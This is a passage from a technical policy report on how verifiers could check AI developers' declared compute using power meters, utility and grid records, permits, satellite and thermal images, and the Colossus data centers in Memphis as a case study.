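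*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tests only partial smoothing, in which the electrical system weakens a narrow band of frequencies around the training rhythm. Removing half of the swing reduced detection by at most 2 percentage points. When smoothing removed 90% to 100% of the signal at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, the tracker found only 45% to 63% of the training runs. The paper does not simulate energy storage large enough to flatten the load completely, but acknowledges that it would erase the signal at that meter.

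The verifier can place its meter between the energy store and the accelerators, where power draw still follows the rhythm of training. It could also meter the store itself, which has to charge and discharge at the same rhythm. Both options are fairly simple if one store serves a whole building or a row of racks. If each rack has its own store, the verifier needs many more meters, placed closer to the chips.

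Smoothing power draw with energy storage changes how the draw varies over time but barely changes total energy use. Storage loses some energy in each cycle, which slightly raises the metered total. A verifier who compares monthly kilowatt-hours with declared chip-hours can treat these losses like any other electrical overhead. But smoothing may hide what kind of work used the energy, so the verifier needs to know where any storage is before drawing conclusions from a flat power trace.

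### Does training's extra energy give it away?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that training unavoidably uses more energy per token than inference, because inference needs only a forward pass through the model and training adds a backward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so training should use roughly three times as much energy for the same number of tokens. They also cite a study of Microsoft's Azure cloud in which inference drew less power than training.

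Training and inference can draw the same power even when they use different amounts of energy per token. Suppose a chip reads prompts at 3,000 tokens a second while drawing 600 watts, or 0.2 joules per token. If training the same model on that chip takes three times as much energy per token and also draws 600 watts, the chip processes 1,000 tokens a second. A meter would show 600 watts in both cases. To tell them apart, a verifier would need a reliable token count, which would have to come from the operator.

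Chips reach similar power levels in training and inference. When Wang and colleagues gave a server more or longer requests, its power rose until the GPU reached its limit, and after that the extra work only took more time. Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. H200s serving prompts of 2,048 tokens stayed within a few percent of their 700-watt limit, so they could draw almost no more power in training.

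Even a trustworthy token count would leave much uncertainty, because the energy per token in inference varies by much more than a factor of three. Across six models and three GPU types, Wang and colleagues found an average of 3.9 joules per generated token when a server handled one request at a time and 0.088 joules when it handled 256, a 45-fold difference. Their formula for one kind of fine-tuning on H200s gives about 0.29 joules per training token for a model with 8 billion parameters. A lightly loaded server can therefore use more energy per token than a training run. The threefold ratio holds for the same model processing the same tokens in the same way, but a verifier would have to know the model, the batch size and the traffic to use the ratio.

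### Inference can have a rhythm too

Measurements in *LLM-PowerTrace* show that the power drawn by serving can have a characteristic frequency. In some tests, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress and made every answer the same length, so requests that started together finished together, and the server then read the next batch of prompts all at once. The simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* assumes that serving has no characteristic frequency, because the mix of requests on a server changes at every step.

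Power changed visibly at each changeover. On four A100s, it stayed at about 1.15 kW except for jumps of about 400 watts every 5.3 seconds. Newer chips showed only small fluctuations in the same test. The time between changeovers ranged from 2.5 to 26.4 seconds across models, chips and numbers of GPUs.

Most of these rhythms are too slow to interfere with the tracker, which detects cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. But the fastest are within that range, and splitting a model across more GPUs shortens the time between changeovers. Each doubling of the number of GPUs cut that time by 24% to 42%. A model with 32 billion parameters changed over every 4.2 seconds on four H200s. If another doubling had the same effect, the model would change over every 2.4 to 3.2 seconds on eight H200s, which the tracker would detect.

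At a large site, the power swings of separate servers would mostly cancel out, because the total swing from independent servers grows only with the square root of their number. Suppose the 10,000 accelerators formed 2,500 servers of four, each with a swing of 400 watts and its own timing. The total would vary by about 400 × √2,500 watts, or 20 kilowatts. One synchronized training job would produce a swing of about 2.25 megawatts, roughly a hundred times larger.

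This calculation assumes that the servers' power draw does not rise and fall in sync. That is likely with public traffic, because people send requests at different times and want answers of different lengths. When Wang and colleagues' two H200s served steady recorded traffic instead of uniform requests, their power draw dipped only occasionally. If many servers started a large batch of similar tasks at once, their power draw could stay synchronized for longer, and nobody has yet measured the effect at a facility meter.

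## Can internal research inference be told from customer serving?

Training and inference are different computations, so a verifier can look for differences between them in the power record. But research inference and customer serving can be the same computation, on the same model and chips. In that case, their power records can differ only if researchers and customers make different kinds of requests, work at different times or accept different response times.

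None of the power studies discussed so far measured internal research inference alongside customer serving. Rahman and Tajdari, for example, sorted their recordings into training, inference and everything else, but did not label them by whom the work was for. The available evidence comes from studies of customer traffic and from developers' disclosures about their own agents, so any comparison is indirect.

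### What research inference consists of

A growing part of internal research inference comes from coding agents, programs in which a model writes code, runs it, reads the result and continues. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organization did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labor. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In January, the agents mainly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, they also did much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of experiments.

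According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company's monitoring system analyzed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all those decisions came from these agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds.

Agents can also work through the night. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 project in which nine agents worked on an AI safety problem for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. Each agent averaged 89 hours, or nearly four days if it ran without a break.

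Other research inference does not need a researcher to enter prompts. Developers test new models on large sets of questions and use models to write synthetic data, which is text for training other models. Reinforcement learning also uses inference to generate rollouts, or trial answers. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, generating and scoring such answers makes up most of reinforcement learning.

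These figures measure agents and dollars, but a verifier needs chip-hours. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### What a change of purpose does to the monthly total

Suppose that in the month when the 10,000-accelerator site had 4.32 million busy chip-hours and used 6.05 GWh in total, the operator moved 650,000 of those hours from customer serving to research inference. This is equivalent to about 900 accelerators running all month. If each handled 30 agents at once, an invented figure, they could support 27,000 agents, nearly as many as Anthropic reported.

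Suppose also that research inference draws 0.05 kW more per accelerator than customer serving. At a PUE of 1.2, the site's total changes by

650,000 × 0.05 × 1.2 = 39,000 kilowatt-hours, or 0.039 GWh

If research draws 0.05 kW more or less per accelerator than customer serving, moving 650,000 busy hours to research changes the monthly total by 0.6%. A 10% error in the estimate of busy power changes the total by 0.518 GWh, which is 13 times as much, and even a 1% error changes it by 0.052 GWh. Moving all 4.32 million busy hours to research would change the total by only 0.26 GWh. For the 650,000 hours to match a 10% error, the two uses would have to differ by 0.66 kW per accelerator, which is almost the difference between a busy chip and an idle one. The 0.05 kW is an assumption, and the real difference could be larger, smaller or in the other direction.

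OpenAI's records show that it once moved GPUs between models while the total allocated hardly changed. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted research use of Astra, then its most capable model. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that the total fell by about 2%. A verifier with only an electricity bill would have had little chance of noticing this shift. The GPUs all stayed in research, but a shift from customer serving to research would have been just as hard to notice.

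### Daily and weekly demand

Customer demand has a daily cycle, so a meter that records power over time provides more information than a monthly total. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users to one commercial inference platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and lower overnight and at weekends. *ServeGen* (2025) found the same afternoon peaks and early-morning lows in other production traces, with an especially large swing for a coding model.

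Research inference that runs unattended need not follow this daily cycle. Suppose 4,000 of the site's accelerators serve customers. Each draws 1.0 kW by day, but overnight 40% of them sit idle with a model loaded and draw half as much. The IT load then falls by 0.8 MW every night. If 900 of the 4,000 instead run research inference at full power around the clock, the nightly dip shrinks to 0.62 MW.

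The change of 0.18 MW is about 2.6% of the site's average IT load of 7 MW, which is proportionally larger than the change in the monthly total. Calibration errors also affect it less, because the verifier compares the site with itself at another hour, which cancels any constant error in idle power or other IT energy. A meter on the IT load would work better than one on the whole building, which would also measure the daily cycle in cooling.

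The verifier would still need to know how deep the dip should be. *Prism* (2025) examined traces from two inference providers, Hyperbolic and Novita AI, and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. For individual models, the request rate at a given time of day was highly unpredictable from day to day. The total across many models is probably steadier, but it changes over longer periods. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, daily requests rose until late summer and autumn, then declined into early 2026.

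Serving customers across time zones flattens the daily cycle in demand. If demand in each region followed a smooth 24-hour wave, two equally large groups of customers eight hours apart would produce a combined wave half as deep, relative to total demand, as either group's alone. If the groups were twelve hours apart, the variation would cancel out. Customers also buy work that can run at night, such as having a model go through every text in a database. *Shift Parallelism* (2025) reports that such batch jobs arrive as thousands to millions of requests at once. A site that fills its quiet hours with batch jobs could serve only customers and still draw nearly constant power.

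Research inference may also have a daily cycle, because researchers start agents and often have to steer them. OpenAI found at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If most of a developer's researchers work in one city, their agents could follow office hours more closely than a worldwide customer base does. Whether a load is flat or has a strong daily cycle is therefore weak evidence of whether it comes from research or customers.

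An operator may also mix the two uses for ordinary economic reasons. Compute that customers do not need at 3 a.m. is still valuable to researchers, and OpenAI says, in discussing its own restrictions, that freed compute naturally flows into other research. Research use would then rise as customer demand fell, and the total would be flatter than either use alone.

A recorded reference can also go out of date quickly. Willison (2026) estimates from an OpenAI chart that the median researcher's daily agent spending was near zero in February, about $150 to $165 in early summer and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the jump began when employees gained access to Astra. If chip use grew in proportion, a verifier relying on a June measurement of research inference would have underestimated the late-August level by a factor of about four.

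### Batch size and response times

When nobody is waiting for an answer, an operator can process many requests together and keep its chips busy. Wang and colleagues found that sudden changes in power were largest at intermediate loads and smallest when long prompts held the GPU at its power limit. A large evaluation run or synthetic-data job would therefore probably draw high, steady power.

A busy customer service does too, as Wang and colleagues showed by replaying recorded traffic on H200s. The distinction that matters for power is between interactive and batch work, and customers and researchers both run each kind. *Shift Parallelism* describes the two kinds using only customer traffic. It counts agents as interactive because they send a few requests at a time and wait for each answer before continuing. A researcher's coding agent works the same way and may need answers just as quickly.

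Bursts of requests are no better for telling internal research from customer serving. *ServeGen* found that requests for role-playing chat arrived evenly all day, while those for general-purpose models came in bursts, probably because customers' programs submitted many at once. A developer's internal evaluation script would also produce bursts.

Looser response times could still affect average power, since tests by Lei and colleagues showed that an operator can save energy by accepting slower responses. If a developer promised its customers fast answers but let its researchers wait, the chips serving customers would spend more time loaded but inactive. To use this difference, the verifier would need the response-time targets for both groups and measurements of the same model under each. Without them, it could not tell slow research from a cheaper, slower service for customers.

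### Reading prompts and generating tokens

Reading a prompt draws more power than generating an answer, so a workload's mix of the two could give it a recognizable profile. In Nixon and colleagues' trace, users sent 35.8 trillion tokens and received 2.5 trillion, a ratio of about 14 to 1. The average request had roughly 5,800 tokens of input and 410 of output.

The ratio depended strongly on the kind of work. MiniMax-M2.5, which customers used heavily for coding and agents, had longer inputs and shorter outputs than the platform as a whole. DeepSeek-R1, which produces long chains of reasoning, had the most output relative to input of the three models that Nixon and colleagues examined closely. DeepSeek-V3.2, which customers used mainly for chat and role-playing, was close to the overall pattern.

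Token counts do not translate directly into power, however. A server can store its intermediate results for a text and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. Agents often benefit because they resend their earlier work at each step. For most requests in the trace, the server had stored results for either nearly all of the prompt or almost none of it. A 50,000-token prompt could therefore require a long burst of high power or hardly any computing. Generation also took most of the time between request and answer, even though it involved far fewer tokens.

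Even a perfect measurement of the balance between reading and writing would identify only coding agents, which outside customers also run. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found that coding was a main use of its programming interface, through which customers' own software calls its models. The report classed 77% of business use there as automation, compared with about half of use on Anthropic's chat website. Research inference is also too varied to have one profile. Coding agents read far more than they write, while generating synthetic data and reinforcement learning probably involve much more writing.

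### Weight updates in reinforcement learning

A model that serves customers normally keeps the same weights, the parameters learned in training, until the developer releases a new version. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights and sends the new version to the servers that generate the next answers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the interval between updates at a few minutes, about the time it takes to generate the answers, and reports that the interval is growing because answers are taking longer to generate.

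If the servers stop generating while they load new weights, their power should dip at each update. A verifier needs a reading at least every 90 seconds to detect a three-minute cycle, far less often than the search for training requires. A day would contain 480 cycles, so averaging them might reveal even a small dip. The tracker described earlier would miss the dip because it searches for much faster cycles.

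The size of the dip is not yet known. Wang and colleagues list no reinforcement-learning or agent runs in their dataset, and the other power measurements discussed so far do not isolate the effect either. If a developer updates its servers one after another, the dips will partly average out in the site's total.

Customer platforms also load models. Nixon and colleagues counted 875,921 serving instances over the year, or about 2,400 a day, and each presumably loaded a model when it started. These starts follow demand, so they should be less regular than the model updates in a single reinforcement-learning run. Regular updates would be the most direct sign of research inference in a power trace, if someone can show that a meter can detect them. They would not help identify coding agents, evaluations or synthetic data generation, because these use finished models.

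### Records that show purpose

Internal and customer inference differ in who sent the request, which serving systems already record. For each request, the trace from Nixon and colleagues includes the model, an anonymized user, the server that handled it, the start and end times, and the number of input, output and stored tokens. With a similar log, a verifier could estimate the chip time behind each request, total it by account and classify each account as internal or external. The last step would require real identities, since an anonymized number does not show who employs the user.

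The content of requests is less reliable for telling the two apart, and inspecting it is more intrusive. Anthropic sorts sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, into nine kinds of work, including testing code and orchestrating other agents. Outside customers do all nine, and some do AI research. Content also gives an incomplete picture of many customers' work, because Anthropic can link requests into whole workflows in Claude Code but analyzes each tool use in isolation for API customers.

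Developers also keep detailed records of their internal agents. Mint reports that all actions by agents on Anthropic's main internal platform pass through an automated monitor, and OpenAI has classified its agents' tokens by research task. In a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute went to safety work, as did about 12% of the part that AI drives. A company that can divide its research compute by purpose could presumably separate research from customer serving, though OpenAI cautions that its figures cover most but not all agent use.

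The operator produces all of these logs, so the verifier needs a way to test them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk-assessment teams have. Such evaluators could trace a sample of logged requests back to the account and the server.

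Billing records can be checked with customers and banks, which the operator does not control. If the operator says that 650,000 chip-hours went to paying customers at $3 each (an invented price), it should have received about $1.95 million. An auditor could compare this with bank records and ask a sample of customers to confirm their invoices. The operator may assign a price to internal use, as in OpenAI's figures, but no outsider pays it. The check works less well for free services, which serve customers without invoicing them, and for subscriptions, whose price does not depend on how much the customer uses.

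Customer requests also have to come from outside the site, while an agent that runs in the same data center as its model can exchange thousands of messages with it without using the external connection. Counting traffic at the site's boundary could therefore show that an operator received too few requests to account for the customer serving it declared. The traffic would be easy to store, since at about four bytes per token, all the text in Nixon and colleagues' one-year trace comes to roughly 150 terabytes, or 5 megabytes a second. But researchers may connect from outside too, and encryption hides who is sending what unless the operator shares its keys or its address records.

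*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* objects that network taps and on-chip logs require trust in hardware the operator controls, and that interviews require trust in the operator's staff. An electricity meter can help with part of this problem by showing, for example, that a server drew full power for six hours in which its log lists no requests, though it cannot confirm that a request came from a customer.

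## What can grid and utility records show independently?

A verifier can also test the operator's logs against records that other organizations keep for their own purposes. A utility measures electricity because it wants to be paid, and an air-quality regulator lists generators because they pollute. The figures below for electricity and gas meters are typical of large customers and vary by country:

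| Record | Who holds it | Time resolution | Accuracy | Operator's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | Utility | A month, or 15 to 60 minutes for interval data | Usually within 1% | Low, but the meter misses on-site generation |
| Grid load measurements | Grid operator | Seconds | Good for a substation, often poor for one customer | Low |
| Connection agreement | Utility | One figure until the parties amend it | Exact limit, no evidence of use | Operator requests the figure, utility approves it |
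| Generator permit | Air-quality regulator | Months to years | Lists planned equipment | High, since the operator writes the application |
| Fuel deliveries | Gas supplier | A day or a month | Within about 1% for gas, 15% for the electricity made from it | Low |
| Statutory energy report | Government agency | A year | Depends on the operator | High |
| Satellite image | Imaging company | Weeks to months | Within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases | Some, through the choice of cooling equipment |
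| Thermal image | Whoever flies the camera | One moment | Shows which machines are hot | Low if the flight is unannounced |

### What each record can test

A connection agreement sets the most power a customer may draw from the grid, which limits how many chips can run at once. Suppose the 10,000-accelerator site has a contract for 15 MW. At a PUE of 1.2, its IT load cannot exceed 12.5 MW, enough for 12,500 busy accelerators at 1.0 kW each, or 2,500 more than the operator declared. The agreement does not show how much power the site actually uses. In *Information Is Power*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maksimov points out that data centers report their peak demand when they apply for a connection, but not how their load will behave.

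The monthly bill can be used to calculate a maximum number of busy chip-hours. At the same PUE, the site's 6.05 GWh leaves 5.04 GWh for IT equipment. At 1.0 kW per busy chip, that could power at most 5.04 million busy chip-hours, and only if every other chip was switched off. The operator declared 4.32 million, so a verifier with no other evidence about the idle chips could not rule out another 720,000.

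Interval data show how the load changed during the day. A 15-minute reading averages over about 900 iterations of a training run, so it hides the one-second power cycle of those iterations and the few-minute cycle of weight updates in reinforcement learning. The daily cycle of customer demand and the start and end of large jobs remain visible.

This makes interval data useful for checking a pause. If the operator stopped a training run on 5,000 accelerators but left the programs loaded, each chip's draw might fall from 1.0 to 0.5 kW. The site's metered draw would fall by about 3 MW, more than a third of its 8.4 MW average, and the record would show when the pause began to within 15 minutes. If the operator gave the chips other work, the draw might not fall.

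Grid operators take readings every few seconds, but usually at substations that serve many customers. According to Maksimov, most large loads have no real-time monitoring of their own, so engineers who investigate a sudden drop in demand have to use recordings from nearby. Detecting the rhythm of training takes about two readings a second, so a verifier would normally need its own meter at the site.

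Fuel records help estimate electricity use where a site generates its own. Suppose the example site ran on small gas turbines and received gas containing 17 GWh of energy in a month. These turbines convert roughly 30% to 40% of that energy into electricity, depending on the model, the load and the weather, so the site would have had between 5.1 and 6.8 GWh. A busy chip-hour uses 0.9 kWh more than an idle one, so this 1.7 GWh range corresponds to about 1.9 million busy chip-hours, or 44% of the number declared. Meters on the generators' output would remove most of this uncertainty, but they usually belong to the operator.

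Permits and images help establish a site's size. Data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the permit file gives their number and size. Developers often install enough backup capacity to power the whole site at peak load. However, according to *Methodology*, Epoch AI's explanation of how it estimates the size of AI data centers, backup capacity can be much lower than peak load, increasingly so at the largest AI sites.

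Epoch's researchers therefore also count cooling equipment in satellite images, since nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate the heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. Then

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

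The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers saw seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 MW using standard conversions.

Some estimates are less accurate. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they estimated 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Where they had other figures for comparison, their cooling estimates were 77% to 118% of those figures, but they had also used them to tune the model. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At the example site, an error of that size could mean 4,000 more accelerators than the operator declared.

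Images can also help find data centers that nobody has declared. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest has not necessarily gone undetected, because Epoch leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. However, Epoch acknowledges that sites below 100 MW are harder to find and could add up to a lot of computing capacity.

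### The Colossus data centers

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now owned by SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. Many outsiders have counted the sites' turbines, chillers and substations, so a reader can compare most of the records in the table for a single operator.

Colossus 1 runs partly on grid power. In May 2025, MLGW (2025), the city's electricity, gas and water utility, reported that it was supplying 150 MW and that xAI had asked for another 150 MW. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of both sites, infers from satellite images that the second substation is finished, which would bring grid supply to 300 MW. Cleanview also counted 12 gas turbines of about 16.5 MW each, or 198 MW. The site could therefore draw roughly 500 MW from the grid and turbines combined.

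Estimates of the computing equipment fit this figure well. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts IT power at 340 MW. Multiplying this by 1.4, Epoch's default ratio of peak facility power to IT power for companies other than the largest cloud providers, gives 476 MW. Anthropic, which rents all of the site's computing capacity, reported more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. The GPU counts in earlier reports total 230,000.

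A verifier who knew only about the 300 MW grid connection would have missed more than a third of the equipment, because at the same ratio that connection supports an IT load of 214 MW. MLGW also supplies the site with gas through an enlarged connection that xAI paid for, so one utility holds both records a verifier would need to estimate the site's total electricity use.

Colossus 2 is harder to check through utility records. In July 2025, MLGW (2025) stated that it supplied about 0.5 MW to the address under an ordinary service agreement and was not powering the supercomputer. That was before the first large cluster there started, around October, but Cleanview found that the site still had no utility power in May 2026. All of its electricity came over xAI's own connection from gas turbines at a former power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

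Several estimates are available for the middle of 2026:

| Evidence | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines in satellite images, mid-May | 1,300 MW | Generating capacity |
| SpaceX's share prospectus | 830 MW | Power of the AI servers |
| The same figure × 1.14 for storage and networking | 946 MW | IT power |
| Cooling equipment in satellite images, June | 850 MW | IT power the equipment could cool |
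| Turbines, converted by Epoch | 900 MW | IT power the turbines could supply |

The last three figures, from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), are within about 11% of each other, which is closer than Epoch's usual error range. However, only the cooling and turbine figures are independent of the company. The 946 MW figure depends on the prospectus, which gives 210 MW for the first cluster of chips, 220 MW for the second and more than 400 MW for the next phase. False statements in a prospectus carry legal liability, so it is better evidence than a social media post, but the company still wrote it.

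Outside evidence has also contradicted the operator. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Epoch published a satellite image that, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch's timeline gives 239 MW of IT power for that month. An image makes it easy to catch an exaggeration by a factor of three or four, but it would not reveal a 10% error.

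Two teams counted the air-cooled chillers at the site's first phase, and both put its capacity at about 200 MW. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 119 chillers on August 22, 2025, and Epoch counted 121 on September 8. The prospectus later gave 210 MW for the cluster. Estimates of the number of chips differ more. The prospectus implies at least 440,000 GPUs by mid-2026, while Cleanview gives roughly 550,000, about a quarter more.

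In the spring of 2026, permits were a poor guide to the generating equipment at xAI's Mississippi site. The state's environmental regulator approved 41 permanent generators in March, with a total capacity of about 1.2 GW, but xAI had installed none of them by mid-May. The site instead had 1.3 GW of turbines on trailers, which needed no permits for up to a year because the regulator classed them as mobile. A verifier adding up the permits would have estimated the site's capacity almost correctly, even though the permits covered none of the turbines there.

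The number of turbines was also in dispute. The lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, alleged at least 27 as of April 7, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in images from mid-May. Some of the difference is due to growth. Clubic's *Le data center xAI d'Elon Musk fonctionnerait avec près de 50 turbines* reports that xAI added 19 turbines between March 25 and May 2 and that the regulator did not require advance notice. On October 30, a federal judge found that the turbines were not mobile sources and let the lawsuit proceed. If that view prevails, permit files should become more complete.

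A thermal camera can show how many turbines are running, not just how many are installed. In 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal group that opposed the turbines at Colossus 1, photographed 35 there from the air. The mayor of Memphis said xAI had told him that only 15 were operating. Days later, a second flight with a thermal camera found 33 of the 35 giving off significant heat, according to SELC's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*. SELC had an interest in the result, but others can examine images like these. The images cover only a few minutes, and a hot turbine may be running at half power.

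None of these figures gives the energy the sites used. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) places Colossus 2 second in the world in November, but notes that a facility may not always run at full capacity. A verifier would need the turbines' output or their gas consumption to test a monthly declaration of chip-hours at Colossus 2.

### What separates a utility bill from AI use

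On-site generation is the largest source of error in a comparison based on the utility bill. If Colossus 2 ran its 946 MW of IT equipment at full power for a 30-day month, it would use about 681 GWh before cooling. If the utility supplied a constant 0.5 MW that month, the bill would show 0.36 GWh, or about 0.05% of that use.

Backup generators cause a smaller version of the same problem. Maksimov describes an incident in Virginia where voltage fluctuations made 60 data centers disconnect from the grid and switch to their own generators. Events of this kind have reduced demand on the Texas and eastern US grids by about 1,500 MW each. A utility's record would show a steep drop even though the chips may have kept running, so a verifier checking a declared pause would have to rule out a switch to generators.

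Batteries can smooth out the daily cycle in power use as well as the swings caused by training. Many operators have ordinary reasons to charge them at night, when electricity is cheap, and this fills in the dip that falling customer demand would otherwise leave in the interval data. Cleanview estimates from satellite images that Colossus 1 has about 120 MW of battery capacity, more than a third of its IT power. The utility's meter there records the combined load of the computers, cooling and batteries, minus what the turbines supply.

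Ownership and use can also differ. SpaceX owns the chips at Colossus 1, but Anthropic uses them all. If Anthropic declared its computing, the matching electricity record would be in another company's name. Epoch AI lists three users at Colossus 2: Anthropic, the coding-software company Cursor, and the owner itself. The site's total electricity use could be compared with the sum of their declarations, but a mismatch would not show which declaration was wrong. Epoch notes that agreements about who rents which data center are often secret.

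A commercial data center may host a bank's servers beside a room of AI accelerators, all behind one utility meter, so the reading can include electricity unrelated to the declared AI compute. Company-wide figures are even less useful, because a firm such as Amazon can combine its data centers with its warehouses and grocery stores. Maksimov reports that, of 13 major operators that a 2024 study examined, only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware. Operators can also move work between sites when power is expensive, so a fall in consumption at one meter may correspond to a rise at another in a different utility's area.

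### What the law makes operators report

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation already require data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report to a European database every year. They report the energy use of the whole site and of the IT equipment separately, so a verifier would not have to guess the PUE. They do not report chip-hours or the share of AI work, and the public sees only aggregates. The directive exempts data centers that serve only defense and civil protection, though an international verifier might particularly want to see those.

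The United States has so far relied on voluntary surveys. EIA (2026), the federal agency for energy statistics, launched three pilots in March covering Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked each about at least one data center. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA described the pilots as a step towards a mandatory national survey and said they would cover on-site generation. The Office of Senator Warren argues that a 1974 law already lets the agency demand data from facilities that use a lot of energy.

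EIA proposed the national survey on November 27. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the form would go to about 1,400 respondents with data centers designed for at least 1 MW of IT load and would cover the previous year. The notice does not specify whether responses would be mandatory, and the public can comment until January 26, 2027. Under a federal law that protects the confidentiality of statistical data, EIA would publish only aggregates. A verifier could use these aggregates to judge whether the declarations were plausible in total, but not to test any individual declaration.

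Other measures would collect data from utilities, which is more promising for verification. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), reports that Congress passed an act on December 1 requiring EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, which utilities file annually. It also reports that federal regulators have approved a proposal for utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. If these reports are accurate, the government would receive figures that did not come from the data-center operator, at least for electricity from the grid.

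Grid reliability has been a stronger motive for these changes than AI policy. On May 4, 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the power grid, issued a highest-level alert about risks from data centers and other large computing loads. It first urged grid companies to collect detailed information about these loads. But as Maksimov explains, NERC's standards bind the companies that own, operate or use the transmission system as a business, and a data center is normally just a customer, so its owner did not have to answer. NERC has since sent regulators a proposed standard for computing loads of 50 MW or more on high-voltage connections, according to 商傳媒.

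Such a standard could yield much more detailed data than an annual survey. Maksimov wants large loads to submit models of their electrical behavior and real-time consumption profiles, and to install more recorders. She also wants EIA to require separate figures for training and inference, and suggests that it anonymize the data before publication. The operator would have to supply the split between training and inference, so it would be another declaration for a verifier to test.

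State rules provide some of the missing information when a site connects to the grid. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new customers of 75 MW or more to tell the utility about their backup generators and about similar connection requests elsewhere in the state. These disclosures help establish a site's size and could point to a second site, but they do not regularly show how much electricity either site uses.

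A utility usually cannot release a customer's records without consent or a legal order. MLGW's public statements about xAI are unusual, and they give connection sizes instead of monthly consumption. The simplest remedy is for the operator to authorize the release of its billing and interval data when it submits its declaration. The utility should then send the data directly to the verifier, because a copy that passes through the operator is much weaker as independent evidence.

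### Can a verifier trust the utility?

When a national regulator checks a private company, the utility's records are good evidence because the utility owns the meter and would lose money by recording too little. It also keeps these records whether or not anyone asks about AI. A false reading would be hard to hide within the utility, because the energy leaving a substation has to match the total on its customers' meters plus small losses. A very large customer has some influence over the utility, but paying for equipment, as xAI did for a substation in Memphis, does not give the customer control of the meter.

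Under an international agreement, the suspected party may be the state itself. The Chinese state owns the country's main grid companies and could instruct them, the environmental regulator and the statistics office to produce figures that agree. A Chinese verifier would have a similar worry about Memphis, since the city owns MLGW and the federal government owns the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies MLGW's power.

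The American government has already sided with the operator of Colossus 2. In June 2026, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit about the turbines, arguing that the site supports crucial national security operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The court refused. The government's support shows that it can have a strong interest in keeping such a site running, although supporting a company in open court is very different from falsifying a meter reading.

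Even if the same government controls all the records, discrepancies between them can expose a false declaration. Economists came to doubt China's growth figures this way. But this works best when nobody expects the comparison, and a state that signs an AI agreement would know in advance which figures had to match.

Satellite and thermal images are the only records in the table that another state can collect without help from the utility, the grid operator or the regulator. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to evaluate states' nuclear declarations and plan inspections. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one of several methods for monitoring AI agreements. At Colossus 2, they would have been enough to reveal a site several times larger than declared, but not to check a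 month's chip-hours. To check chip-hours, a verifier dealing with a state would have to treat the utility's figures as part of the state's declaration and test them with its own meters.

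## How would a verifier carry out the reconciliation?

A verifier with its own meters on site can estimate how much computing the data center did in total and how much of it the declared work accounts for. The difference is computing that the operator has yet to explain. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to calculate this difference, all of which require the verifier to confirm by other means that the declared work ran.

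### Counting chip-hours

The simplest method compares hours with hours. The verifier counts the active chip-hours from meter readings. It then calculates how many chip-hours the declared operations needed:

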